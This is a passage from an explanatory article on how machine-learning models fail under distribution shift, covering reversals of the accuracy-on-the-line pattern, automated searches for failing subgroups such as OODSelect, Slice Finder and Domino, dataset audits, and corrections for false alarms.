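Here $\beta(\text{Acc}_0)$ is the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted set for a model with ordinary accuracy $\text{Acc}_0$. In the earlier comparison of drops and ratios, System A went from 90% to 72% and System B from 75% to 66%. If the line predicts 74% for A and 58% for B, then A has an effective robustness of −2 points and B has +8. B copes with the change better than expected from its ordinary accuracy, although A still gets more of the shifted inputs right.

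The score excludes improvement that any better model would show, and few training methods did well by it. In Taori and colleagues' tests, only training on more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. One network trained on 11,000 picture categories was 2.1 points above the line, while another trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

High effective robustness doesn't make a model a good choice. In a test on neighbouring video frames, networks trained against adversarial attacks were on average 6.7 points above the line, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without that training. Taori and colleagues therefore wanted a method to raise accuracy on the shifted set as well. Miller and colleagues showed that even a useless change can easily raise effective robustness. A model that sometimes replaces its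 answers with random guesses becomes less accurate on both tests, yet can end up above the line.

### What the line seemed to imply

Models that are more accurate on ordinary test data are usually more accurate on shifted data too. If they had become more accurate mainly by relying on spurious correlations, they would do worse on shifted data, because a spurious correlation helps a model where the link holds and misleads it where the link reverses. Salaudeen and colleagues write that researchers have often taken this pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In a large 2022 study, for example, Wenzel and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

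Miller and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that where the line holds, the model that does best on the ordinary test is also the one to choose for the shifted data, but they also published exceptions. One was Camelyon17, where models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from their training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Their mathematical explanation of the line also assumes that the shift is independent of the models. If someone who knows the models chooses the shift, the relationship can be completely different.

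In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of a network that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained the last layer of each copy many times on Camelyon17, for between one and ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, the models with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in accuracy at the familiar hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when they added models deliberately trained to rely on different features.

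Teney and colleagues could also make the downward slope disappear. When they plotted all ten copies together and kept only the models with ten passes of training, the points formed a vertical band, as in Wenzel and colleagues' study. They concluded that earlier studies had missed the downward slopes because the models in those studies were too similar. They found the same kind of trade-off, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, including the waterbird photographs described earlier. On those datasets, a developer who chooses models by ordinary accuracy will pass over the ones that do best after the shift.

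The choice of inputs can also cause reversals. In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun and colleagues compared models' ordinary accuracy with their performance on individual pictures. They built CIFAR-10-NEG, a set of pictures on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues introduced OODSelect, a method that searches for such sets automatically.

### How OODSelect works

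Suppose three models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras. At a new site, 700 photographs are in daylight and 300 are infrared.

| Model | Familiar sites | New site, daylight | New site, infrared | New site, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 50% | 67.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 40% | 75% |

Over all the photographs, accuracy rises from A to C. On the infrared ones it falls, perhaps because the better models rely more on colour. Anyone who had labelled the infrared photographs would notice. OODSelect looks for a subset like this without labels for the groups:

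1. Train many models on the same data, varying their design, starting point and training settings. Measure each model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs.
2. Run every model on every out-of-distribution input. Record the results in a table *Z*, where $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model *i* gets input *j* right and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Choose a subset size *S*, then search for the *S* inputs on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy.
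4. Check the result on models that played no part in the search.

The correlation runs from −1, where the points lie on a falling line, to 1, where they lie on a rising one. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so OODSelect gives each input a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Model *i*'s accuracy on the weighted inputs is

$$\text{Acc}_i(s) = \frac{\sum_j Z_{ij}\,s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

An optimiser then adjusts the weights in small steps to minimise

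$$\text{corr}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_0),\ \Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}(s))\Big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation across models. The second is a penalty of strength λ that keeps the total weight close to *S*. In practice most weights end up near 0 or 1, so the inputs with high weights form the subset.

The search can get stuck, so failing to find such a subset doesn't prove that none exists. For one Camelyon hospital, the search found correlations of −0.91 with 1,000 tissue images and −0.99 with 5,000, but +0.07 with 2,500.

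### Results on seven test sets

The largest reversal involved chest X-rays. Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections to tell whether an X-ray shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. The correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on the full set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. (The paper's results table gives 0.85 for the full set and −0.46 for a subset of that size.) The correlation was −0.99 with 10,000 X-rays and about zero with 60,000.

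For each test set, the next table shows the largest subset that Salaudeen and colleagues reported with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, which they count as a reversed line. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| Test set | All inputs | Correlation, all | Subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
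| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| VLCS (everyday objects) | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
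| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 | −0.30 | +0.35 |

The evidence is weakest for PACS, where models learn from photographs, paintings and cartoons and must then recognise sketches. The subset contains only 250 sketches, its correlation has a standard error of 0.17, and the rank correlation is positive. Salaudeen and colleagues say that the rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged. This claim is fair for most of the table but hard to defend for PACS and the fifth Camelyon hospital, where better models tended to rank higher on the subset too. They acknowledge that the size of the subsets varies greatly and that some datasets may have no such subset.

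The size of a subset can also exaggerate how many inputs show a reversal. Suppose accuracy on 1,000 images falls from 60% for the weakest model to 40% for the strongest. Adding 9,000 images that every model gets right raises those figures to 96% and 94% but doesn't change the correlation between plain accuracies. A subset of 55,000 X-rays may therefore include some on which better models do worse and many more on which the models hardly differ.

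There is another reason to think the slope on the 55,000 X-rays is probably gentle. With plain accuracies, the slope over all the X-rays is the average of the slopes on the two parts, weighted by their sizes. The overall line can rise only if the upward slope on the other 16,433 X-rays is more than three times as steep as the downward slope on the 55,000.

### Testing the finding

An optimiser with thousands of inputs to choose from can find patterns that are only due to chance. Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this by splitting the models at random. They used 60% to choose the subset and 20% to choose the settings, and calculated the published correlations on the remaining 20%. Chance errors by individual models would not carry over to new ones, so the reversals must reflect something the models have in common.

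Models of similar design might share quirks, so the team also ran the search on some families of networks and tested the result on others. The reversal on the chest X-rays weakened but didn't disappear.

Random subsets gave similar results to the full test set, except when they were very small. With 55,000 random X-rays, for example, the correlation was 0.84. Testing on fewer inputs therefore doesn't explain a reversal.

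Salaudeen and colleagues checked whether OODSelect was just collecting hard cases by comparing its selections with the inputs that the most models got wrong. If every model fails on an input, that input can't separate good models from bad ones, and the correlation is about zero. The two sets differed clearly for the X-rays. With 10,000 of them, the correlation was −0.37 for the most misclassified and −0.99 for those OODSelect selected. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. With 5,000 images from the fifth Camelyon hospital, the two figures were −0.44 and −0.43, and with 800 from VLCS they were −0.23 and −0.33, a difference well within the standard errors.

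Inputs that every model gets wrong may involve spurious correlations too. Şimşek and colleagues describe pictures of planes over the sea that resemble the ship category because of their background. If all the models label such a picture "ship", OODSelect will have trouble finding it because it relies on differences between models.

These checks vary the models or the way of choosing inputs, but none tests the reversal on new inputs. The final calculation uses the same 55,000 X-rays that the search picked. A stronger test would be to define the subset by a rule, such as "patients with fluid around the lungs", and calculate the correlation on new X-rays that fit the rule.

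Such a rule is hard to find. In Terra Incognita, the chosen pictures include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the rejected ones resemble the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Among the X-rays, pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, appear in 68% of the chosen images and 61% of the full set. Salaudeen and colleagues say that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with these conditions. This modest over-representation is weaker evidence for that claim than a result showing that performance on all such patients fell as overall performance rose. The chosen X-rays also differed from the full set in how often they showed support devices, such as the chest drains that misled an earlier network. When the team asked language and vision models to describe the subsets, one description of the PACS sketches was "extreme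 weather conditions", and the team judged the results unreliable.

Wrong labels could produce the same reversal. In a task with two possible answers, the true answer to a mislabelled X-ray is marked wrong and the false one is marked right. Better models will therefore score worse on mislabelled X-rays, whatever their design, so testing new models or new families of networks wouldn't reveal that the labels were wrong.

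Vision-language models provide some evidence against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested these models without training them on the datasets and didn't find the reversal. The models' accuracy on the chosen subsets rose with their accuracy on the ordinary test data, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon. If the subsets consisted mostly of mislabelled inputs, the better models should have scored worse on them here too, provided the models were accurate enough for the labels to matter.

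Salaudeen and colleagues don't take the result as proof that vision-language models are robust. Testing for the reversal means comparing data a model learned from with data it didn't, and that distinction may not exist here. These models weren't specifically trained on either dataset, so both may be unfamiliar to them. Or the models may have learned from both, since the datasets are public. Either way, the result doesn't show whether they would do worse on some part of a test set that really differed from their training data.

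In the published abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of input. This limited claim fits the experiments better than the wording in the preprint's abstract, which was that the correlation is "often" such an artifact.

### The claim that the best model is the worst

A university article, MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, puts the result much more strongly. It quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The two ends of that range correspond to the PACS and chest X-ray subsets. But a negative correlation describes a tendency across many models, and the single best model may not follow it. Here are five invented models:

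| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on the subset |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 88% |
| B | 75% | 86% |
| C | 80% | 82% |
| D | 85% | 78% |
| E | 90% | 84% |

The correlation after the probit transform is −0.62, close to the figure for the X-rays. Model E, the best on ordinary inputs, ranks third of five on the subset, and D ranks last. With hundreds of models and a correlation of −0.3, ordinary accuracy would explain only 9% of the variation on the subset, so there would be many exceptions. The claim fits PACS especially poorly because better models tended to rank higher on that subset.

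The example also shows that accuracy on the subset can be good, since all five models get at least 78% right. Salaudeen and colleagues report that in the real experiments, some models were near or below chance on the Terra Incognita subset, while every model was above chance on the Camelyon subsets.

Researchers could use the table of right and wrong answers that OODSelect builds to calculate any one model's accuracy on the subset and its rank among the others. Those two figures would show whether the model was the worst and whether the difference was large enough to matter.

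### Whether a correlation that helps overall is spurious

Salaudeen and colleagues discuss another interpretation of their results, which they connect with Wenzel and colleagues. If relying on a feature raises accuracy on the shifted data as a whole, the feature still predicts the answer there, and it is odd to call the link between them spurious. On this view, a search for inputs where the link fails will always find some, because almost no useful feature predicts the answer every time.

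They reply that an average is too narrow a measure of harm. They give the example of occupation and gender. If the two are linked throughout society, data from almost anywhere will contain the link, and a recommendation system that relies on it will seem to do well in both the old setting and the new one. It will still make worse recommendations for people who don't fit the pattern.

The disagreement is partly about the word "spurious", since whether a link is spurious depends on which settings matter. If the 71,433 X-rays have the same mix of patients as the hospital that will use the model, the model with the best average will make the fewest errors there. A clinic whose patients mostly resemble those in the subset might do better with a different model. OODSelect also doesn't identify the feature behind a reversal. The paper's title attributes reversals to spurious correlations, which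 is a reasonable interpretation, but the search only shows that models with better averages do worse on certain inputs.

In another 2025 paper, Salaudeen and other co-authors make a related argument about the tests themselves, asking in the title whether benchmarks with accuracy on the line are "misspecified". According to their summary, their theoretical analysis suggests giving priority to datasets without accuracy on the line. ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is linked to the answer, shows why. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) discusses a version with three parts, in which colour points to the right answer 90%, 80% and 10% of the time.

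Suppose one model looks only at colour, and another looks at shape and is right 75% of the time everywhere. If developers train on the part of the data where colour predicts the label 90% of the time and test on the part where it does so 80% of the time, the colour model wins by 80% to 75%. This counts as an out-of-distribution test because the two parts have different distributions, but it rewards the reliance on colour that such tests are meant to expose. On the part where colour misleads, the colour model scores 10% and the shape model scores 75%.

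This is a strong objection to using a test with a rising line as proof that a model doesn't rely on shortcuts, but a weaker reason to prefer the shape model, which is better only if colour might start to mislead. Someone who knows that the link will always hold loses 5 points by choosing the shape model.

### Choosing a model in practice

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on every new out-of-distribution benchmark and treating large subsets as separate tests. This takes a lot of computing, since it uses 710 to 4,200 models per dataset, but the team has published its subsets so that others needn't repeat the work. Scores on these subsets, like those on OODBench, need careful interpretation because models' errors helped select the inputs. Taori and colleagues found that this kind of selection clearly affected results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had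 misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance, and scores rose steeply only above that model's accuracy.

Models need to be chosen carefully even when they come from a specialised training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) uses seven datasets to compare methods meant to help models cope with new settings, and finds that careful ordinary training did as well as any of them. The paper argues that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose among the models it produces.

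Group accuracies can guide that choice if the group labels are reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested this on the Follicles dataset. With correct labels for the misleading feature, the model with the highest validation score also did best on the test data, though models with similar validation scores still differed noticeably there. Choosing a model this way was about as good as picking one at random when the labels came from an automatic method.

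Methods that predict a model's accuracy without using correct answers are also risky here. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed when the groups involved a strong spurious correlation. They did much better on PACS when the groups were object categories, with average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the predicted and actual rankings of models.

A hospital comparing three products can have doctors check a few hundred X-rays from each patient group it is concerned about, then score every product on each group. This doesn't require thousands of models, but the hospital has to know which groups to check.

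## Finding failing groups that nobody has labelled

Several methods search automatically for failing groups that nobody has thought to check. They need only one model's errors, whereas OODSelect compares many models. Some try combinations of recorded attributes, such as age and scanner type, and others group images by what they show.

### Searching combinations of recorded attributes

Suppose a company records ten yes-or-no facts about every invoice its program reads, such as whether it is handwritten and whether it comes from abroad. For each fact, the definition of a group can require a yes, require a no or leave the matter open. That gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible groups, not counting the one that leaves everything open. With twenty facts there are about 3.5 billion. In general, if attribute *j* has $m_j$ possible values,

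$$\text{number of possible groups} = \prod_j (m_j + 1) - 1$$

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe Slice Finder, which avoids most of these combinations by starting with the broadest groups. It takes a model and a table of inputs with their attributes and right answers. For each input it calculates a loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Its more thorough search then works as follows:

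1. Divide numerical attributes into ranges and form every group with a single condition, such as "country = Germany".
2. Compare each group's average loss with the average for all other inputs, and keep the group as a candidate if the difference is large enough.
3. Test the candidates for statistical significance, largest first, and report those that pass.
4. Add one more condition to each group that was not reported, and repeat until the list is as long as the user asked for.

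The size of the difference in step 2 is an effect size, which measures the gap in standard deviations:

$$\varphi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{L_{\text{group}} - L_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{group}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}}$$

Here *L* is the average loss and σ² is the variance of the loss across inputs. Slice Finder needs both checks because a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large group, and a big difference in a tiny group may be due to chance.

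Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. The top five results were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463), wives (1,406) and two small groups with particular capital gains. Husbands and wives make up nearly all the married people, so three of the five results describe largely the same problem.

*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which checks every group that meets a minimum size set by the user, say 5% of the dataset. It needs the right answers and the model's answers, but no probabilities. The user picks a rate, such as the error rate, and DivExplorer calculates each group's divergence, which is the group's rate minus the rate for the whole dataset. Adding a condition never makes a group larger, so if "handwritten and from abroad" covers less than 5% of the dataset,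 the search can skip every narrower version of that group. It can't skip groups by error rate in the same way, because the error rate can rise or fall as a group gets narrower.

An artificial dataset shows why this matters. It has 50,000 rows and ten attributes, each 0 or 1. Pastor and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when the attributes *a*, *b* and *c* are all equal, then reversed the right answer for half of those rows. If the classifier had learned its rule perfectly, the error rates would be:

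| Group | Error rate |
|---|---|
| All rows | 12.5% |
| *a* = 1 | 12.5% |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | 25% |
| *a* = 1, *b* = 1 and *c* = 1 | 50% |

Checking one attribute at a time would reveal nothing. DivExplorer ranked the two groups with three equal values at the top. On its default settings, Slice Finder stopped at pairs of values because their error was already high enough to pass its threshold. It found the groups with all three values when the team raised the threshold. The results differ partly because Chung and colleagues, who developed Slice Finder, prefer broad groups that are easy to understand and affect many inputs.

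The error rate for a broad group can hide differences within it, though. Pastor and colleagues also examined COMPAS, a program that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It rated 8.8% of the people who did not reoffend as high risk. That rate was 15.0% for African-American men, but among them it was 9.7% for those with no prior offences and 26.7% for those with more than three.

A complete search produces a long list, such as the 4,534 groups DivExplorer returned on census data with a minimum group size of 5%. Pastor and colleagues cut that list to 40 by removing every group in which at least one condition could be dropped without changing the divergence by more than 5 points. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also uses a minimum size, but prioritizes expanding the groups whose differences look least like chance. *Divisi* (2025) extends this kind of search to text, using about 145,000 language-model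 responses to find which prompts lead to unsafe answers.

### How Domino groups images by content

Photographs and X-rays often come with few recorded attributes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that learned to detect birds from photographs in which birds usually appear against the sky. The program reports birds in empty skies, but the dataset has no column for "sky". The paper's method, also called Domino, looks for unlabelled failing groups like this one in three steps.

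Domino first uses CLIP, or another network trained on images and text, to turn each picture into a list of features, called a vector. Pictures of skies get similar vectors, and the word "sky" gets a vector close to theirs.

Next it sorts the pictures into clusters. Ideally, the pictures in a cluster have similar content, the same right answer and the same answer from the model, such as empty skies that the model labelled "bird". If picture *i* has vector $z_i$, right answer $y_i$ and model answer $\hat{y}_i$, Domino adjusts the clusters to maximise

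$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(j)\,P(z_i \mid j)\,P(y_i \mid j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid j)^{\gamma}$$

$P(j)$ is the share of pictures in cluster *j*, and the other terms are the probabilities of that vector and those answers within the cluster. The number γ sets how much weight the answers get. When γ is zero, clusters depend only on content and may mix the model's successes with its failures. When γ is very large, Domino may group all false alarms together, whatever the pictures show.

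Finally, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase from a prepared list. It averages the vectors in the cluster, subtracts the average vector of the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the result.

To measure how well this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests in which they knew the failing group. In each test, they either made a group rare in the training data, linked it to the right answer, or gave it wrong labels. Domino found the group in only 36% of the tests, but this was a clear advance, about 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The naming step can also fail. For everyday photographs, Domino ranked the right name first in 35% to 41% of tests, depending on the type of weakness.

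If a network gives similar vectors to X-rays with and without a chest drain, the clustering step can't separate them. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared networks on photographs with simulated errors. They took the cluster that best matched the failing group and checked the ten pictures that fitted it most closely. With CLIP's vectors, an average of 57% of those pictures belonged to the failing group, 9 points more than with vectors from a network trained on images alone. Because this measure uses only ten pictures, a high score doesn't show that the cluster covers the whole group.

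Domino's clustering step also did worse than a very simple baseline when the weakness came from a correlation. The baseline just sorts pictures by the right answer and the model's answer, so all false alarms, for example, go in one group. The correlation probably caused most of the errors in one such group, so that group already matched the failing one.

Some phrase always scores highest, even if the pictures have nothing in common or the right phrase isn't on the list, so the description can be wrong. The model may also seem to fail on a cluster because the labels are wrong. Someone has to look at the pictures to tell whether the model or the labeller made the mistake.

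### A test on chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of Domino on chest X-rays. It forms clusters without using the correct labels, so hospitals can also use it on new, unlabelled images.

They first used software to add two misleading marks, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag in the bottom-left corner, to some of the X-rays. In the training and validation data, each mark appeared on 80% of the X-rays with the disease and 20% of those without it. This created four known groups: X-rays with neither mark, only the lines, only the tag, or both. Both marks appeared on 64% of the diseased X-rays but only 4% of the others, so the classifier could gain a lot of accuracy by relying on them.

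Bissoto and colleagues then ran the discovery method without any information about the marks and measured the results on test images in which the marks were equally common with and without the disease. The method formed separate clusters for all four groups, with slight mixing, and the clusters' accuracies revealed the gaps between the groups. An analysis with only the lines labelled missed the much larger gaps caused by the tag. The team calls this a sanity check because they chose marks with a strong effect. It doesn't show that the method would find a rare or subtle mark.

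For their main experiment, Bissoto and colleagues used 223,228 real X-rays and a model that detects enlarged hearts. They fitted 15 clusters on 22,263 validation images, then measured accuracy on 22,281 separate test images assigned to those clusters, so chance errors in the validation images can't explain the differences in accuracy between clusters. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, a wider gap than the range of about 80% to 95% across groups based on recorded attributes such as sex, age and camera angle.

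However, the comparison favours the clusters because the method forms them partly from the model's answers. In the worst cluster, the model reported an enlarged heart in nearly every image, whether or not the heart was enlarged. On the whole test set, the model is 87% accurate, finds 47% of enlarged hearts and correctly clears 94% of the others. These figures imply that it is right about 58% of the time when it reports an enlarged heart and about 91% of the time when it doesn't. Sorting the X-rays by the model's answer alone would therefore produce almost the same range of accuracy as the 15 clusters, without revealing anything about the patients.

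Other clusters are more informative. The second-worst cluster, with 76% accuracy, contained many patients with pacemakers. The team retrained the model to do better on this cluster, and the model's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on patients with and without the disease) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain may be partly luck.

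The cluster descriptions also need careful reading, because they list traits that are common in a cluster, and patients with those traits may not belong to it. The model found only 10% of enlarged hearts in a cluster described as "high BMI, males", and Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics to a doctor. But across the test set, the model found 47% of enlarged hearts in patients with a body mass index above 40 and 48% in men, about the same as for everyone. The paper gives no figure for heavy men as a group, so a hospital that referred all of them might be acting on a weakness that affects few of them.

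### Checking the training data first

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents G-AUDIT, which measures two properties of each recorded attribute to look for risky ones before anyone trains or tests a diagnostic model.

Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the right answer. If *Y* is the right answer, *A* the attribute and *H* a measure of uncertainty, then

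$$\text{utility} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

with an adjustment for chance. Detectability is how well a network can work out the attribute from the image. Drenkow and colleagues train a network to predict the attribute, then measure how much its predictions reveal about the true value in images left out of its training. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both. For example, the name of the hospital might predict the disease perfectly, but a model can't use it if nothing in the image gives the hospital away.

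If a disease affects how an image looks, the network might guess the attribute from signs of the disease. G-AUDIT prevents this by training separate networks for images with each right answer. The team applied it to a collection of 25,331 pictures of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
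| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions pose the greatest risk, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The network could infer the original dimensions even though the team had resized every image. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility, so a model would gain little by using it as a shortcut. A model could still be less accurate for some skin colours than for others, but G-AUDIT doesn't measure this.

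To estimate the damage, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with a chosen link to the right answer, trained a model, and then reversed the link in the test images. When the mark had the same utility as the riskiest attributes, the model's AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a change of clinic would rarely reverse a link completely. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method for medical images, gives the risk scores some experimental support. Its experiments with hundreds of trained models showed that the method reliably found nearly invisible artificial marks.

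G-AUDIT can examine only what someone has recorded. Drenkow and colleagues write that it would automatically detect problems such as the chest drains in pneumothorax X-rays, but in Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study, a radiologist had to label the drains first. G-AUDIT also scores attributes one at a time. In DivExplorer's artificial data, *a*, *b* and *c* together determine the original right answer, but each has zero utility on its own. An expert has to review the high scores, because an attribute such as age may be a legitimate medical clue.

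### False alarms in a search over many groups

The main objection to searching for failing groups is that anyone who examines enough groups will find some that look bad by chance. Suppose a search tests 1,000 groups and the model is equally accurate on all of them. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the search will wrongly flag about 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 groups as failing. Chung and colleagues note that even eight independent tests have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm.

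Real failures are hard to find among these. If the model fails on 20 of the 1,000 groups and the test detects 80% of real failures, the search will report 16 real failures and about 49 false ones. The false ones can also look serious. If every group has 50 inputs and a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest score among the 1,000 will typically be about 74% by chance.

One remedy is to search on one half of the data and confirm on the other:

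1. Split the data at random, keeping all images of the same patient in the same half.
2. Search the discovery half as freely as you like, then write down a short list of suspect groups with their exact definitions.
3. Test only those groups on the confirmation half, and report the accuracy measured there.

In the example with no real failures, the search puts about 50 groups on the list. Testing them on the confirmation half at the 5% level leaves two or three false alarms. The Bonferroni correction removes most of those by dividing the level by the number of tests. With 50 tests, the level for each group becomes 0.1%, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. Without the split, the correction would have to cover all 1,000 groups, at a level of 0.005% each.

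The split leaves each group with half as many inputs in the confirmation half, so its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide, and a real but small failing group may not be confirmed. The confirmation half can also be used only once. If a team sees its list fail, changes the search and tries again on the same half, it is again picking from many results.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni, and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups. To use it, sort the *m* p-values (the probability of a gap at least that large if the group had no real deficit) from smallest to largest, and find the largest *k* for which

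$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

The next step is to report the first *k* groups. With α at 5%, about one in 20 reported groups may be a false positive, which is acceptable if someone will examine each group anyway.

Both methods require the number of tests in advance, but a Slice Finder user may keep asking for more groups. Slice Finder therefore uses α-investing, which starts with a budget for false alarms. Each test draws on the budget, and each discovery adds to it. Slice Finder uses the whole available budget on each test, on the assumption that the broad groups it tests first include many of the real failures.

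Bissoto and colleagues used separate test images and a Bonferroni correction, and 11 of their 15 clusters still differed significantly in accuracy from the rest, so chance can't plausibly explain most of the gaps. But these safeguards deal only with chance. If a hospital often mislabels one type of X-ray, the model will appear to fail on it in both the validation and test images. Both sets also came from the same collection, so the results don't show whether the model would do badly on the same clusters at another hospital.

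### Failures that a search can't reveal

None of these methods can find a failure on inputs that the data doesn't contain. If one patient in 10,000 has a certain implant, a random test set of 22,281 X-rays will include about two that show it, too few to form a cluster. The set will include no X-rays from a scanner that the hospital buys next year. Splitting the data doesn't help, since both halves lack the same cases.

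A group can also be common in the data but missing from the attributes or vectors that the method uses. Bissoto and colleagues repeated their search with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text. The gaps were similar in size, but four of the 15 clusters were now linked to lung disease, compared with none before. Both searches used the same X-rays and heart model, so the first search missed these groups because of how its vectors represented the images.

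Sometimes the method finds a group of patients, but nobody can tell what they have in common. Bissoto and colleagues compared their clusters with the recorded attributes but couldn't fully explain several of them. In one cluster, the model found only 22% of enlarged hearts, and no recorded attribute was strongly linked to it. Software can still assign new patients to that cluster, so the hospital can send them to a specialist. But the hospital can't ask staff to watch for such patients or collect more of their X-rays for training until someone works out what they share.

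## Detecting and explaining a change that the score does not show

Suppose the accuracy of a company's invoice-reading program falls from 89% to 70% after the company takes on new suppliers. If hard invoices have become more common, retraining with more weight on the hard invoices already in the training data may be enough. If the suppliers send a kind of invoice the program has never processed, the company has to collect examples of it. If the right answers have changed, some of the old training data is now wrong. The score is 70% in every case, so the company needs another way to find the cause.

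The earlier split into changes within groups and changes in shares requires a list of groups that occur both before and after the change. With dozens of recorded features, almost every input is its own group, and some inputs occur in only one setting. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a method that handles both problems if the company has some correct answers from each setting.

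### Dividing a fall in accuracy into three parts

Call the old distribution P and the new one Q. For inputs with features *x*, let $R_P(x)$ be the model's error rate in the old setting and $R_Q(x)$ its error rate in the new one. If the two differ for the same *x*, the relation between input and answer has changed. But nobody can measure $R_P(x)$ for a kind of input that never occurred in the old setting. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two error rates only on a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both settings:

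$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ measure how common an input is in each setting. If either is zero, the input has no weight in S. The change in the error rate is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{new or rare inputs}}$$

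where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the distribution in its subscript. For the invoice reader, the figures might be:

| | Old share | New share | Share in S | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed | 80% | 40% | 66.7% | 5% | 8% |
| Handwritten | 20% | 40% | 33.3% | 35% | 38% |
| Photographed | 0% | 20% | 0% | unknown | 58% |

The old error rate is 11%. It would have been 15% with the shares in S, so 4 points of the rise come from more hard invoices. Replacing the old error rates with the new ones raises it to 18%, so 3 points come from a changed relation. The actual new error rate is 30%, so the remaining 12 points come from invoices that were new or rare.

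Cai and colleagues warn that the boundary between the two parts that come from a change in inputs is somewhat arbitrary. In this example, photographs account for only 8 of the 12 points, and the other 4 arise because handwritten invoices are more common in the new setting than in S.

With many features, nobody can fill in such a table, so the method estimates the averages by weighting individual inputs:

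1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled inputs from each setting.
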